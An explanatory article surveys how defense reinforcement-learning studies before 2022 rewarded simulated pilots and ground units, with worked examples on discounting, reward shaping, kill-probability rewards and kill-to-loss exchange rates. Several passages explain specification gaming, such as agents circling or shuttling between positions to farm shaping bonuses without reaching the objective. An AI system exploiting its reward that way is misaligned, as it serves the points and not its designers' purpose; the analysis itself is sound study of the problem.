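# How Defense Reinforcement-Learning Studies Before 2022 Rewarded Their Agents, and What the Agents Learned

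## What a reward function does, and which studies are examined

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the highest total of numerical rewards. In the decade before 2022, defense laboratories, military schools and aerospace firms used it to train simulated fighter pilots, ground units and commanders. Many wanted better opponents for human trainees. The computer-controlled aircraft and vehicles in a military simulation, called computer generated forces, usually follow rules that engineers write by hand, which takes time and specialist help. Others wanted a wargame enemy that could learn to beat a given strategy, or software that could suggest plans to a commander's staff.

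Each project needed a reward function, the formula that turns events in the simulated battle into points. The learning program, or agent, starts with no information about the purpose of a battle and learns good and bad conduct only from those points. Anyone judging the trained agent therefore has to look first at how the points are awarded.

### From single actions to a return

Källström and Heintz (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer Generated Forces using Open-Source Software*, describe the learning problem in the standard way, as a Markov decision process. A state is a description of the battle at one moment: where the units are, how much damage they have taken, how many missiles remain. An action is something the agent can order in that state, such as turning, firing or holding still. The simulation then produces the next state, often with an element of chance, and the reward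 function attaches a number to the step. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return of one battle is

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, 10 points received one step from now count as 9, and 10 points received two steps from now count as 8.1.

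A small invented battle makes this concrete. Two Blue tank platoons must cross a river that one Red platoon guards. The designer awards 10 points for destroying the Red platoon and 10 for crossing, and deducts 10 for a lost Blue platoon. Blue can rush. It then risks losing a platoon at step 1 with probability p, destroys Red at step 2 and crosses at step 3. Or Blue can wait for artillery, which destroys Red at step 3 without loss, and cross at step 4. With γ = 0.9 the expected returns are:

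- Rush: −9p + 8.1 + 7.29 = 15.39 − 9p
- Wait: 7.29 + 6.56 = 13.85

The rush earns more whenever p, the chance of losing a platoon, is below about 17 percent. An agent trained to maximize this reward would therefore accept a risk of up to about one in six, although nobody wrote that rule into the program. If the chance of loss is one half, waiting earns more at the stated penalty of 10 points per platoon, and the rush earns more if the designer sets the penalty below the break-even value of about 3.4 points. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the rush is worth a risk of up to 37.5 percent, because the waiting plan's points arrive later and are discounted more.

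The agent cannot do this arithmetic in advance because it is given neither p nor the effects of its actions. Instead, it fights the battle many times and learns estimates from the results. In Q-learning, one of the older methods, the agent stores an estimate of the return that follows each action in each state. Suppose the estimate for "advance" in the opening state is 4. The agent advances, receives no reward, and reaches a state whose best action has a current estimate of 10. The updated value based on this step would be 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, but with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate moves only a tenth of the way there, from 4 to 4.5. The agent sometimes acts at random, because otherwise it might never try the best plan.

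A table of such estimates works only for tiny problems. *Training Intelligent Red Team Agents Via Reinforcement Deep Learning* (Ballard, 2022), a report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, points out that the list of possible states soon becomes too long to store and that a real battle visits few of them. Most later studies therefore use a neural network, which estimates values or chooses actions even in states that did not occur in training. A policy can also be a script of if-then rules, which is easier to read. *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations* (Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues, 2015), a study from the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory, uses such scripts. One example of a rule is to fire when an enemy appears on radar within 80 kilometers. Learning changes the weights that determine which rules enter the next script.

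### Purpose, game score and training reward

A battle simulation involves three measures of success that are easy to confuse. The military purpose is what a commander wants from the operation or an instructor wants from the exercise. The game score is the simulation's measure of how the battle went. The training reward is the number the agent maximizes.

In one US Army Research Laboratory study, the mission's purpose, the agent's reward and the measure of its performance were nearly the same. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes how the laboratory rebuilt the commercial strategy game StarCraft II to represent a brigade attack named TigerClaw. The Blue force had to cross a wadi (a dry riverbed), neutralize the Red force and control certain places. The game's original score counted the resource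 value of a player's units and buildings. The laboratory trained the agent on a new score instead: 10 points for crossing the wadi and minus 10 for going back, 10 for each Red unit destroyed and minus 10 for each Blue unit lost. It then compared the agent with a human player by total reward and, separately, by Blue casualties. A high total in this comparison is good evidence that the agent learned to earn its reward, but weaker evidence that it fights well, because the human had not spent thousands of battles adapting to the same scoring rules. The casualty count helps, although the reward already includes Blue losses.

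Toubman and colleagues trained agents under three different reward functions and judged them all by the share of trials they won rather than by reward. They acknowledged that pilots in training need opponents that behave realistically, but that all three functions reward optimal behavior. They chose optimal behavior because it is easier to quantify.

A game's score can itself reward the wrong strategies. Alt's (2012) Naval Postgraduate School dissertation, *Learning from Noisy and Delayed Rewards*, used learning agents to check the scoring of UrbanSim, a training game. In one part of the check, Alt ran each of 162 combinations of strategies through a 15-turn game 30 times and recorded the final scores. If a combination scores well but contradicts what the game should teach, students or agents that play for points will learn the wrong lesson.

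Even a designer with a clear purpose must reduce it to one number per step. In air combat, the aims of completing the mission, saving fuel and missiles, and keeping the aircraft safe conflict with each other. The usual solution is a weighted sum, in which the weights reflect the designer's priorities. Källström and Heintz (2019) discuss the alternative of keeping a separate reward for each aim and letting the user set the weights after training. An instructor could then make an opponent bolder or more careful without training a new one.

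### Why designers shape rewards

The simplest reward would be one point for winning and nothing otherwise. This reward is sparse, meaning the agent rarely receives it. It leaves the designer little room to mislead the agent, but it makes learning hard. If a battle has 300 steps and the reward comes only at the end, the agent has no direct way to tell which choices contributed to the result. An untrained agent that acts almost at random may never win, and if it scores zero in every battle, it has nothing to learn from. Källström and Heintz give the example of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must fetch a key before scoring any points. A standard learning agent struggled to leave the first room.

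The usual remedy is reward shaping, in which the designer adds points for intermediate steps, such as getting closer to the target, so that the agent gets feedback before it ever wins. A reward that adds or subtracts points at almost every step is called dense. The Army Research Laboratory used a dense term in OpSim, a military planning simulator in which it also built the TigerClaw attack. Goecks and colleagues report that a unit lost 0.01 points at every step for each kilometer between it and its destination.

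How much to shape the reward depends on what the agent is for. Källström and Heintz (2020), in *Agent Coordination in Air Combat Simulation using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, interviewed experienced pilots and identified three uses for learned opponents. An instructor who wants an enemy that follows a known doctrine needs a detailed, dense reward to build that doctrine into the agent. If a pilot wants an opponent to expose flaws in human tactics, the reward should be sparse and abstract, because every added hint steers the agent toward what the designer already believes. To produce a range of different opponents, they recommend training for several objectives at once.

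Their reconnaissance task illustrates a sparse reward. Two aircraft must visit three points of interest inside a circle with a 20-kilometer radius. At each one-second step, an agent receives 50 points for every point of interest it reaches and loses 1 point. The deduction is the same wherever the aircraft fly, so it encourages speed but doesn't indicate where to go. At most three of up to 300 steps bring a positive reward. Källström and Heintz did not add a bonus for approaching the points, since they saw no obvious way to write a dense reward that represented the goal. Instead, they made the early lessons easier by starting with a circle of 5 kilometers and widening it as training went on. This method, called curriculum learning, does not change the reward function.

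### When a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one family of bonuses is safe in a precise sense. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on their paper, sets out the theorem and its proof. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), the potential, which can be any function of the state. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of the original reward, the shaping reward

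F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that every policy which is optimal with this bonus is also optimal without it, and the other way round.

The reason is that the bonuses cancel along the way. Over a battle of T steps, the discounted sum of F is

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential of the final state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the battle's starting state, and the agent cannot change that. Every policy's return from a given state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the policies' ranking stays the same. Near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal, which matters because training rarely finds an optimal policy.

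The condition on the final state matters in military simulations because they often stop at a time limit with units scattered over the map. If the designer gives different final states different potentials, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the return and can lead the agent to prefer one ending over another.

Now take a bonus outside the family. Let A be a position far from an objective and B a position near it. Reaching the objective from B earns 10 points and ends the battle. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move from A to B and attaches nothing to the move back. With γ = 0.9, an agent starting at A can compare two plans:

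- Go to B and take the objective: 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12
- Shuttle between A and B forever: 3 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.81² × 3 + … = 3 / 0.19 ≈ 15.8

Shuttling between A and B earns more than taking the objective, so the better the agent learns, the more surely it will never take the objective. A potential with Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 3 and zero at the objective removes the incentive to shuttle. The move from A to B now earns 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7, and the move back earns 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3. After discounting, a round trip earns 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0. The direct plan earns 2.7 + 0.9 × (10 − 3) = 9, the same as before shaping.

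Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving toward the goal but did not penalize it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point. The military counterpart is objective farming, in which an agent repeatedly collects the points for an objective and neglects the objective's purpose.

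The theorem concerns the best policy, not the speed of learning. Källström and Heintz add that potential-based bonuses can look strange in air combat when γ is below 1. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the target in kilometers and γ = 0.95. An aircraft 100 kilometers out that flies one kilometer the wrong way receives 0.95 × (−101) + 100 = 4.05 points, a positive reward for a mistake. Flying one kilometer the right way brings 5.95, so the order is still correct, but each move shifts the bonus by only 0.95 from the 5 points the aircraft would receive for staying at the same distance.

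When the potential is positive, the sign of the bonus flips. An aircraft at a potential of 100 must raise it to more than 105 in a single step to earn a positive bonus. If the potential rises by one for each kilometer gained, the aircraft would have to gain more than five kilometers in a one-second step, which no aircraft can do. The theorem still holds because later steps offset the difference, but an agent that has trained only briefly may not have learned this.

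The theorem preserves the aim of the original reward, even if that reward is flawed. If the original penalizes the loss of a platoon too lightly, even a perfectly chosen potential will not correct it. Källström and Heintz note that the guarantee holds only for shaping based on differences of potentials, although another kind of bonus may still do no harm in a particular battle. Points for kills, ground or a good firing position are usually added directly rather than as differences of potentials. They then become part of what the agent is trained to maximize, and the designer has to check their consequences case by case.

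### The studies

The studies below come from open conference proceedings, journals and institutional archives, and the literature reviews in Ballard and in Goecks and colleagues cite several more. Classified work is missing, so these studies probably overrepresent simpler simulations that only approximate real weapons. For TigerClaw, for example, the Army Research Laboratory took weapon ranges from open sources and estimated how much damage each unit could do and survive.

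In the table, an "outcome" reward depends on the result of the battle or mission. "Kills and losses" are units destroyed on either side. "Ground" covers taking, holding or approaching a place, and "position" covers where an aircraft flies relative to others. For two Naval Postgraduate School studies, the last column gives the training choices the researchers varied.

| Year | Study | Institution | Simulation | Task | Reward type, or choice varied |
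|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Alt | Naval Postgraduate School, US | UrbanSim | Choose strategies in a 15-turn training game | Outcome (game score) |
| 2015 | Toubman and colleagues | National Aerospace Laboratory, Netherlands | Air combat simulation with F-16-type jets | Two jets against one on patrol | Outcome; outcome with time and missiles used; chance of a missile hit |
| 2020 | Källström and Heintz | Linköping University, Sweden | Simulator from an operational pilot-training system | Visit three points; strike a defended target with an escort | Outcome (points visited) and time; position, time and target |
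| 2020 | Boron and Darken | Naval Postgraduate School, US | Grid map | Attack a stationary defender | Varied: discount factor |
| 2021 | Goecks and colleagues | Army Research Laboratory, US | StarCraft II, modified | Brigade attack across a wadi | Kills and losses; ground |
| 2021 | Goecks and colleagues | Army Research Laboratory, US | OpSim | The same attack | Kills, losses and damage; ground |
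| 2022 | Ballard | Naval Postgraduate School, US | Hexagon map | Red team learns to beat a trained Blue team | Varied: discount factor, team sizes, Blue's behavior |

Some rows are not fully independent. Ballard built on Boron and Darken's code, so quirks in their simulation may well recur in Ballard's. The two Army Research Laboratory rows share a scenario but differ in simulator, reward values and learning setup, so it is hard to attribute a difference in behavior to the reward alone. Ballard's report is dated January 2022 but describes work from 2021.

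Other studies from the same period include a Swedish one, *Evaluating deep reinforcement learning for computer generated forces in ground combat simulation* (Kamrani, Gisslén and colleagues, 2017), which applied the method to land forces. Ballard names an Australian study by Moy and Shekh (2019), which adapted the game-playing program AlphaZero's approach to wargames, and two Chinese studies from 2020. In one, Wang and colleagues used one network to choose whether a unit moves or fires and another to choose the direction. In the other, Zhang and Xue combined learned value estimates with networks of the kind common in image recognition. The best-known air combat work came from the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which companies' agents flew a simulated F-16.

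These studies are a sample of a fast-growing literature. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, Pierron and Lahire (2026) counted Google Scholar entries with both "reinforcement learning" and "air combat" in the title. They found 3 for 2017, 23 for 2021, and 52 in total for the five years from 2017 to 2021. The count includes university work with no defense sponsor and excludes ground combat, so it gives only a rough idea of how many reward functions designers had written by then.

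## Rewarding the final result: wins, losses and lucky hits

A designer who gives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss does not have to decide whether a pilot should climb, turn away or hold fire, because the reward depends only on the result. Toubman (2020), in *Calculated Moves*, a Leiden University dissertation on air combat, notes that the Go-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero learned from a similarly simple reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

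Besides being sparse, this reward depends on chance. A missile with an 80 percent chance of hitting misses one time in five, and the agent then scores the same zero as it would for an attack that had no chance. Suppose plan A wins 80 percent of battles and plan B wins 60 percent, and the agent tries each once. Plan A scores higher in only 32 percent of these comparisons (0.8 × 0.4), plan B scores higher in 12 percent (0.6 × 0.2), and the rest are ties. The agent would need many more battles to tell which plan is better, but training usually changes its policy before then.

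### Two jets against one

In their 2015 experiment, Toubman and colleagues tried to take this luck out of the reward. Two Blue jets, a lead and a wingman, flew into airspace that a single Red jet was patrolling. Every jet had radar and four medium-range missiles. Red followed one of four scripted tactics:

- Default: Red flew its patrol pattern and attacked the Blue jets when it detected them.
- Evading: Red did the same but also tried to dodge Blue's missiles.
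- Close range: Red held its fire until it was nearer, which left Blue less time to escape.
- Mixed: Red picked one of the other tactics at random, kept it until it lost, and then picked again.

Blue learned by dynamic scripting, in which weights decide which if-then rules enter the next script. The stock of rules included near-copies that differed only in the angle of a turn or the distance at which to fire. After each trial, the program raised or lowered the weights of the rules that had contributed. Toubman gives the formula, in which r is the reward for the trial:

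change in weight = max(100 × (r − 0.5), −25)

A win worth 1 adds 50. A loss worth 0 would subtract 50, but the formula limits the cut to 25. Toubman chose this limit after early trials so that a rule that usually worked would survive an occasional unlucky loss.

Blue received its reward only when a trial ended, so none of the reward functions could guide it during the fight. Because the program only recombines handwritten rules, Blue could not learn a maneuver that the designers had left out. An agent with a neural network has more freedom to find strange ways to earn points.

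Toubman and colleagues ran 150 learning episodes for each pairing of a reward function with a Red tactic. Each episode consisted of 100 consecutive trials, but they extended this to 300 against the evading and mixed tactics because Blue's results had not leveled off by trial 100.

### Three ways to score a trial

The baseline was the win-or-loss reward. The second reward function, based on expert knowledge, gave the result 3/4 of the weight, time 1/8 and missiles 1/8. A winning team earned more for winning quickly with few missiles. A losing team earned more for lasting longer and firing more missiles, since each shot had been a chance to win. Any win was therefore worth at least 0.75 and any loss at most 0.25.

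The new proposal was a kill-probability reward. It ignores whether a missile happened to hit and uses the chance that it would. In the 2015 simulation this chance, written Pk, depended only on the distance d that the missile had flown, in kilometers:

Pk = (80 − d) / 80

Each trial has one point to distribute. The first missile to reach its target earns its Pk, and each later missile earns its Pk multiplied by whatever remains:

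reward for missile n = Pk(n) × (1 − the sum of the rewards for all earlier missiles)

Suppose Blue's first missile flies 72 kilometers and has a kill probability of 0.1, while its second flies 16 kilometers and has a kill probability of 0.8. Blue earns 0.1 for the first missile. That missile has a 0.9 chance of missing, so Blue earns 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for the second. Blue's total is 0.82, which is also the chance that at least one missile hits (1 − 0.9 × 0.2). If the first missile had been Red's, Blue would have earned only 0.72, the chance that Red misses and Blue then hits.

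The same holds for any number of missiles. Each one leaves a fraction 1 − Pk of the remaining point, so a missile's reward equals the probability that all earlier missiles miss and this one hits. If hits are independent, Blue's total is its chance of scoring the first hit, given the shots both sides fired. Because the first hit decided a trial, this reward is the win-or-loss reward with the luck of each missile averaged out, although Toubman describes it as taking winning and losing out of the learning process.

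This averaging requires the fight to continue after a missile arrives. Toubman and colleagues therefore made the missiles harmless under the kill-probability reward. To record a winner, the simulation still determined at random whether each missile would have hit, but the target kept flying either way.

### The gains, and a repeat in 2020

Blue won most often with the kill-probability reward against each of the four tactics. It improved most against the evading Red, where its share of wins rose from around 30 percent to over 70 percent during training. Toubman and colleagues explain that lucky hits and unlucky misses matter more when the target dodges.

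For the dissertation, Toubman repeated the comparison with the sides reversed, so that two Red jets learned to fight one Blue jet, and with a different formula for kill probability (Pk). The table gives the 2015 gains of the kill-probability reward over each alternative, and the final win rates from 2020. The 2015 averages are simple means of the four rows.

| Opponent's tactic | 2015: gain over win-or-loss | 2015: gain over mix | 2020: win-or-loss | 2020: mix | 2020: kill probability |
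|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10.9% | 10.0% | 71.5% | 72.8% | 79.2% |
| Close range | 12.4% | 19.4% | 64.5% | 61.0% | 72.3% |
| Evading | 15.0% | 18.1% | 57.1% | 57.4% | 68.3% |
| Mixed | 11.0% | 15.1% | 60.9% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| Average | 12.3% | 15.7% | 63.5% | 62.5% | 71.5% |

The 2015 gains of 10.0 to 19.4 percent are probably relative increases, not percentage points. In 2020, Toubman reports a rise in the average win rate from 63.5 to 71.5 percent, or 8 points, as a 12.6 percent increase (8 divided by 63.5). If the 2015 figures were calculated the same way, the 11.0 percent gain against the mixed tactic, where Blue finished at around 65 percent, is roughly 6 points.

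The kill-probability reward did not make learning noticeably faster. In 2020, the agents' results leveled off after an average of 26.9 battles with the kill-probability reward and 27.8 with the win-or-loss reward, a difference that was not statistically significant. The benefit of the kill-probability reward appeared later, when the agents trained with the win-or-loss reward had stopped improving.

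### Why the expert mix did not help

In 2015 the mixed reward did worse than the plain win-or-loss reward against three of the four tactics, and Toubman and colleagues concluded that the added expert knowledge had hurt performance. The repeat experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because the mixed reward again averaged lower but only by one point, a difference that was not statistically significant.

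The weight formula suggests why the mix had so little to offer. A loss earns at most 0.25, and 100 × (0.25 − 0.5) = −25, which is exactly the limit on a cut. A team that fought long and fired often before losing was therefore treated no differently from one that lost at once. The designers had graded losses with some care, and the grading had no effect at all. (This is certain only for the 2020 version, but Toubman traces the formula to work from 2014, so it probably applies to the 2015 experiment too.)

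Wins still differed, adding between 25 and 50 to the weights. That can favor a plan that wins less often. Suppose a slow plan wins 70 percent of trials with a reward of 0.80 per win, and a quick plan wins 60 percent with a reward of 0.95. Their average changes in weight are:

- Slow plan: 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 25 = 13.5
- Quick plan: 0.6 × 45 − 0.4 × 25 = 17

The quick plan gains more weight although it loses more battles. An air force short of missiles might want that. But both studies judged the agents only by their wins, so their results don't show whether the mix led to quicker victories or saved missiles.

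### How much of the gain came from removing luck?

The limit of −25 also complicates the main result. In a trial decided by a single Blue missile with hit probability p, the win-or-loss reward changes a rule's weight by 50p − 25(1 − p) on average, which is positive whenever p is above one third. The kill-probability reward changes it by 100 × (p − 0.5), subject to the same lower limit, which is positive only when p is above one half. A rule that leads to shots with a 40 percent chance of hitting therefore gains 5 on average under the win-or-loss reward and loses 10 under the kill-probability reward.

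The new reward therefore discouraged poor shots more strongly and was also less noisy, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. A run without the limit would have separated them, because the average change in this simple case would then be the same under both rewards.

The 2020 formula for Pk gives another reason for caution. It makes a missile certain to kill at ranges up to 50 kilometers. Beyond that, the chance of a kill falls to 0.9 at 63 kilometers, 0.1 at 71 and zero at 80. Luck therefore affects only shots fired from between 50 and 80 kilometers, yet the gain was about as large as before. Perhaps the agents fired many shots in that range, or perhaps much of the gain came from treating bad shots more harshly.

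Trials with harmless missiles also continued after a hit that would have ended a trial in the other conditions, so the agents could learn from later shots.

A commander would worry more that a Red missile lowers Blue's score only if it arrives first. Suppose a Blue missile with a Pk of 0.8 reaches Red, and a Red missile with a Pk of 0.9 reaches the Blue jet a second later. Blue keeps its full 0.8, although in a real fight there would be a 72 percent chance that both aircraft were destroyed. The win-or-loss reward has the same gap, because the trial ends with the first kill and any missile still in the air no longer counts. Neither reward includes a separate penalty for losing an aircraft, so an agent with a high win rate here could still be recklessly trading its own aircraft for Red's.

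The win rates also don't measure whether the agents would make believable opponents. In a later part of the dissertation, Dutch fighter pilots flew against computer-controlled jets, some with learned behavior and some with handwritten behavior from real training simulations. Instructor pilots then rated how often nine kinds of behavior occurred. The ratings for learned and handwritten opponents were statistically equivalent for six of the nine, and Toubman called the learned behavior valid "to a moderate extent". The test did not compare different reward functions.

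### Other attempts to learn from the result

Other designers doubted that their agents would win often enough to learn. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), Lockheed Martin's account of its entry, warns that an agent might never receive the simulator's own reward, and the company's team added dense rewards. The Australian researchers who adapted AlphaZero's approach to a wargame first trained their program on examples of play, which it went on to outperform.

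A closer test comes from China's Zhejiang University. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy for Autonomous Air Combat*, trained one agent on the result of a dogfight plus a penalty for each step of time, and another on the same reward with a dense term for angle and distance. An aircraft won by reaching a firing position, so missile luck played no part. Against a target in level flight, the results after 10,000 test battles from each starting position were:

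| Starting position | Result and time only | With dense term |
|---|---|---|
| Advantageous | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral | 100% | 3.7% |
| Head-on | 73.3% | 7.4% |
| Disadvantageous | 6.6% | 0% |

The dense term was always negative, which may explain the collapse. An agent that loses points at every step has an incentive to end the flight early, even by losing. From the neutral start, this agent's flights averaged 23 seconds, compared with 40 for the other agent.

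When Zhu and colleagues retrained both agents by self-play, in which an agent fights copies of itself, the ranking changed. The agent with the dense term won about 60 percent of the duels between the two. Training was shorter, at 10,000 battles instead of 50,000, which may have hurt the agent with the rarer reward. Shaping helped most when it was temporary. A third agent, which started with the dense term and gradually lost it during training, beat both others in duels and won at least 98 percent of the battles against the level target from every starting position.

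Later work has not ended the disagreement. *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play* (Kliem and Dasgupta, 2023), a US Naval Research Laboratory study, found that well-chosen shaping improved results and training time in a naval capture-the-flag game. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) still describes learning from the result alone as inefficient and unstable, and adds rewards for position and avoiding missiles.

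The best evidence for rewarding only the final result comes from a game with no military sponsor. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for an online strategy game in which two players raise armies, explore a hidden map and try to capture each other's base. The agent received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of self-play games that averaged about 730 turns. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

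Training could not begin with the full game, because an untrained agent almost never captures a base by accident. Straka and colleagues first placed the bases two to six cells apart, then moved them farther apart in stages. They also tested shaping on smaller training runs. After 24 hours, agents trained with shaping led those trained without it by 150 points on the Elo scale used in chess, enough to win about 70 percent of games between them. After 48 hours, the lead had shrunk to 90 points, or about 63 percent.

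An earlier Generals.io agent, trained with less computing power, had needed shaping to avoid an overly aggressive style that opponents could exploit. The later agent's success also depended on a simulator that can run more than 40 million turns per second, whereas the Dutch agents learned from a few hundred battles at most. Straka and colleagues showed that enough practice can overcome the rarity of wins. But fights in Generals.io are settled by subtracting one army's size from the other's, so the larger army always wins, and their agent never had to learn from a good shot that missed by chance.

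## Setting the value of a kill against the value of a loss

A reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a defeat does not penalize an agent for the aircraft or platoons it loses while winning. Designers who care about those losses usually add points for each enemy unit destroyed and subtract points for each friendly one. The ratio between the reward and the penalty largely determines which fights the agent will enter.

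### Reading the exchange rate off a published reward

The exchange rate is the number of enemy units the agent must destroy to offset losing one similar unit of its own. It equals the penalty for losing a unit divided by the reward for destroying a similar one. In the StarCraft II version of TigerClaw, both values are 10 points, so the exchange rate is 1, and the agent gains points from a trade only if it destroys more platoons than it loses.

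The exchange rate also sets the odds an agent will accept. Suppose a fight always ends with exactly one of two units destroyed, and call the exchange rate x. Attacking pays when Blue's chance of winning is above x / (1 + x):

- x = 0.5: above 33 percent
- x = 1: above 50 percent
- x = 2: above 67 percent
- x = 5: above 83 percent

A low penalty for losses relative to the reward for kills encourages the agent to accept heavy losses in reckless trades, while a high penalty encourages too much caution. Park, Logie and colleagues (2022), in *Peering Through the Fog of War*, warn that combining a reward for destroying the enemy with a penalty for losses can produce an agent that avoids fighting.

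Dividing one value by the other is only a first step. A flat value per unit makes a scout platoon count as much as a tank company. Points that accumulate at every step can outgrow both the reward for kills and the penalty for losses, and some formulas switch the penalty off. In those cases the reader has to add up the reward over whole battles.

Equal weighting of kills and losses has remained in use. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024) keeps the 10-point values for TigerClaw and applies them to a second map. To encourage Blue to defend on that map, it omits the points for terrain.

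### Atlatl's game score and training reward

Atlatl is a turn-based wargame on a map of hexagons, developed at the Naval Postgraduate School for AI experiments. On each turn, a player can order each unit to move or fire. Infantry can fire only into a neighboring hexagon. Cannon and Goericke (2021), in *Using Convolution Neural Networks to Develop Robust Combat Behaviors Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained Blue agents in Atlatl, mostly against Red units that followed simple scripts.

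Each unit starts with a strength of 100, and damage is not random. On open ground, an infantry unit firing at other infantry inflicts damage equal to half its own strength, so a unit at full strength inflicts 50 points and a unit at 50 inflicts 25. The game removes any unit that falls below 50. Black and Darken (2024), in *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the other side then gets credit for the strength the unit had left. When a unit drops from 50 to 25, its owner therefore loses 50 points of strength, not 25.

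The game score in the 2021 thesis adds 1 for each point of strength Red loses and subtracts 2 for each point Blue loses, an exchange rate of 2. Cannon and Goericke present the double weight as a way to simulate the defender's advantage, not as an estimate of what Blue's units are worth to a commander. In the version Black and Darken used three years later, both sides' losses count equally. Holding a city also changes the score, but the two-against-two battles below contain no cities.

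The agents did not train on this score. Their reward for a turn was:

- if the score rose during the turn: the rise × (Blue units alive / Blue units at the start)
- otherwise: 0

The thesis calls the result a "discounted" reward, but the multiplier has nothing to do with the discount factor γ.

The worked examples in the thesis count Blue's fire and Red's fire as separate turns. Blue never loses strength when it fires, so without cities all its losses occur in turns when the score drops, and the formula replaces each drop with zero. The agent therefore never receives a negative reward for losing a unit, and the loss only reduces the multiplier on Blue's later rewards.

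This gives a Blue unit an implied value that falls as the battle goes on. If Blue would still destroy all the remaining Red strength R, losing one of its n original units takes away R / n points. In a battle of two against two, that is 200 / 2 = 100 points before the first kill, the same as the value of a full-strength Red unit. It is 50 points after the first kill and zero after the last. The game score deducts 200 points for the loss of a full-strength Blue unit at any stage of the battle.

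Each unit is worth less in a larger force. In the thesis's largest battle, 12 Blue units faced 6 Red ones. Excluding the city points, the implied value of a Blue unit starts at 50 points and falls to about 8 when one Red unit remains. On the final turn, when Blue can earn nothing more, the reward gives it no reason to keep its units out of Red's range.

Losses still matter indirectly, because a destroyed unit cannot fire and a damaged one fires weakly. This was enough to teach most of the agents the sound tactic of moving two units next to a Red unit on the same turn, so that Red could hit only one of them before both fired back.

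### Two against two

In this scenario, two Blue infantry units attack two Red ones. Red's units never move, but they fire at any Blue unit next to them and pick a target at random if there are two.

Blue's best plan under the training reward starts by moving both units next to the first Red unit. Red fires and takes 50 points from one of them, which lowers the score by 100. Blue's units then inflict 50 and 25 points, enough to remove the Red unit and earn the full 100. The score is now back at 0, the reward is 100, and Blue has one unit at 100 and one at 50. When the two attack the second Red unit in the same way, the outcome depends on which one Red randomly targets. The table shows the running score and reward for both outcomes.

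| Event | Red hits the weaker unit: Blue strengths | Score | Reward | Red hits the stronger unit: Blue strengths | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Red unit destroyed | 100 and 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 and 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Red fires | 100 | −100 | 100 | 50 and 50 | −100 | 100 |
| Blue fires | 100 | −50 | 125 | 50 and 50 | −50 | 150 |
| Red fires | 75 | −100 | 125 | 50 | −150 | 150 |
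| Blue destroys the second Red unit | 75 | −50 | 150 | 50 | −100 | 175 |

The ending with the better score earns the lower reward because the reward formula counts Blue's units when Blue scores, whatever their condition. When Red hits the stronger unit, both Blue units survive to fire once more at the full multiplier, although each has only half its strength.

One sentence in the thesis gives the second ending a score of −75, while a table and a figure give −100. The correct score is −100, because Red loses 200 points of strength and Blue loses 150, and 200 − 2 × 150 = −100. The average of the two endings' scores is −75, which may be how that number got into the text. The test results also support −100. Five agents trained from fixed starting positions had average scores between −70.5 and −77.5, and no agent could have averaged below −75 if the endings were worth −50 and −75.

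The same results show the reversal in practice. One agent averaged a score of −70.5 and a reward of 160.3, which matches the table if Red hit the stronger unit in about 41 of 100 test battles. Another averaged a score of −77.5 and a reward of 163.8, which matches if Red hit that unit in about 55. The second agent had a worse score but a better reward because Red happened to hit the stronger unit more often.

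Because Red chose at random, the reversal probably did little harm. In a battle where Blue could influence Red's choice, Blue would receive 25 more points of reward for an ending that scores 50 points lower. Cannon and Goericke had used a better multiplier in their first two-against-one battles, the share of Blue's strength remaining rather than the share of its units. In the two-against-two battle, that multiplier would give rewards of 118.75 and 112.5, in the same order as the scores.

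The game score and the training reward also differ in whether they favor attacking. Red never leaves its position, so Blue scores 0 if it stays away. The first attack also leaves the score at 0, and the second lowers it by 50 or 100. Blue therefore gets its best game score by never attacking or by stopping after it destroys one Red unit. The thesis lists −50 and −100 as the optimal scores, but they are optimal only for an agent that maximizes the training reward.

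In the second attack, Blue loses 87.5 points of strength on average and destroys 100 points of Red's, so attacking improves the score only if the penalty for each lost Blue point is below about 1.14. The attack therefore lowers the score under the thesis's penalty of 2 and raises it under the 2024 penalty of 1. An agent trained on the raw 2021 score might well have learned to stay put, so ignoring losses had a practical benefit, but it also meant that the agent's reward did not reflect what Blue lost in each attack.

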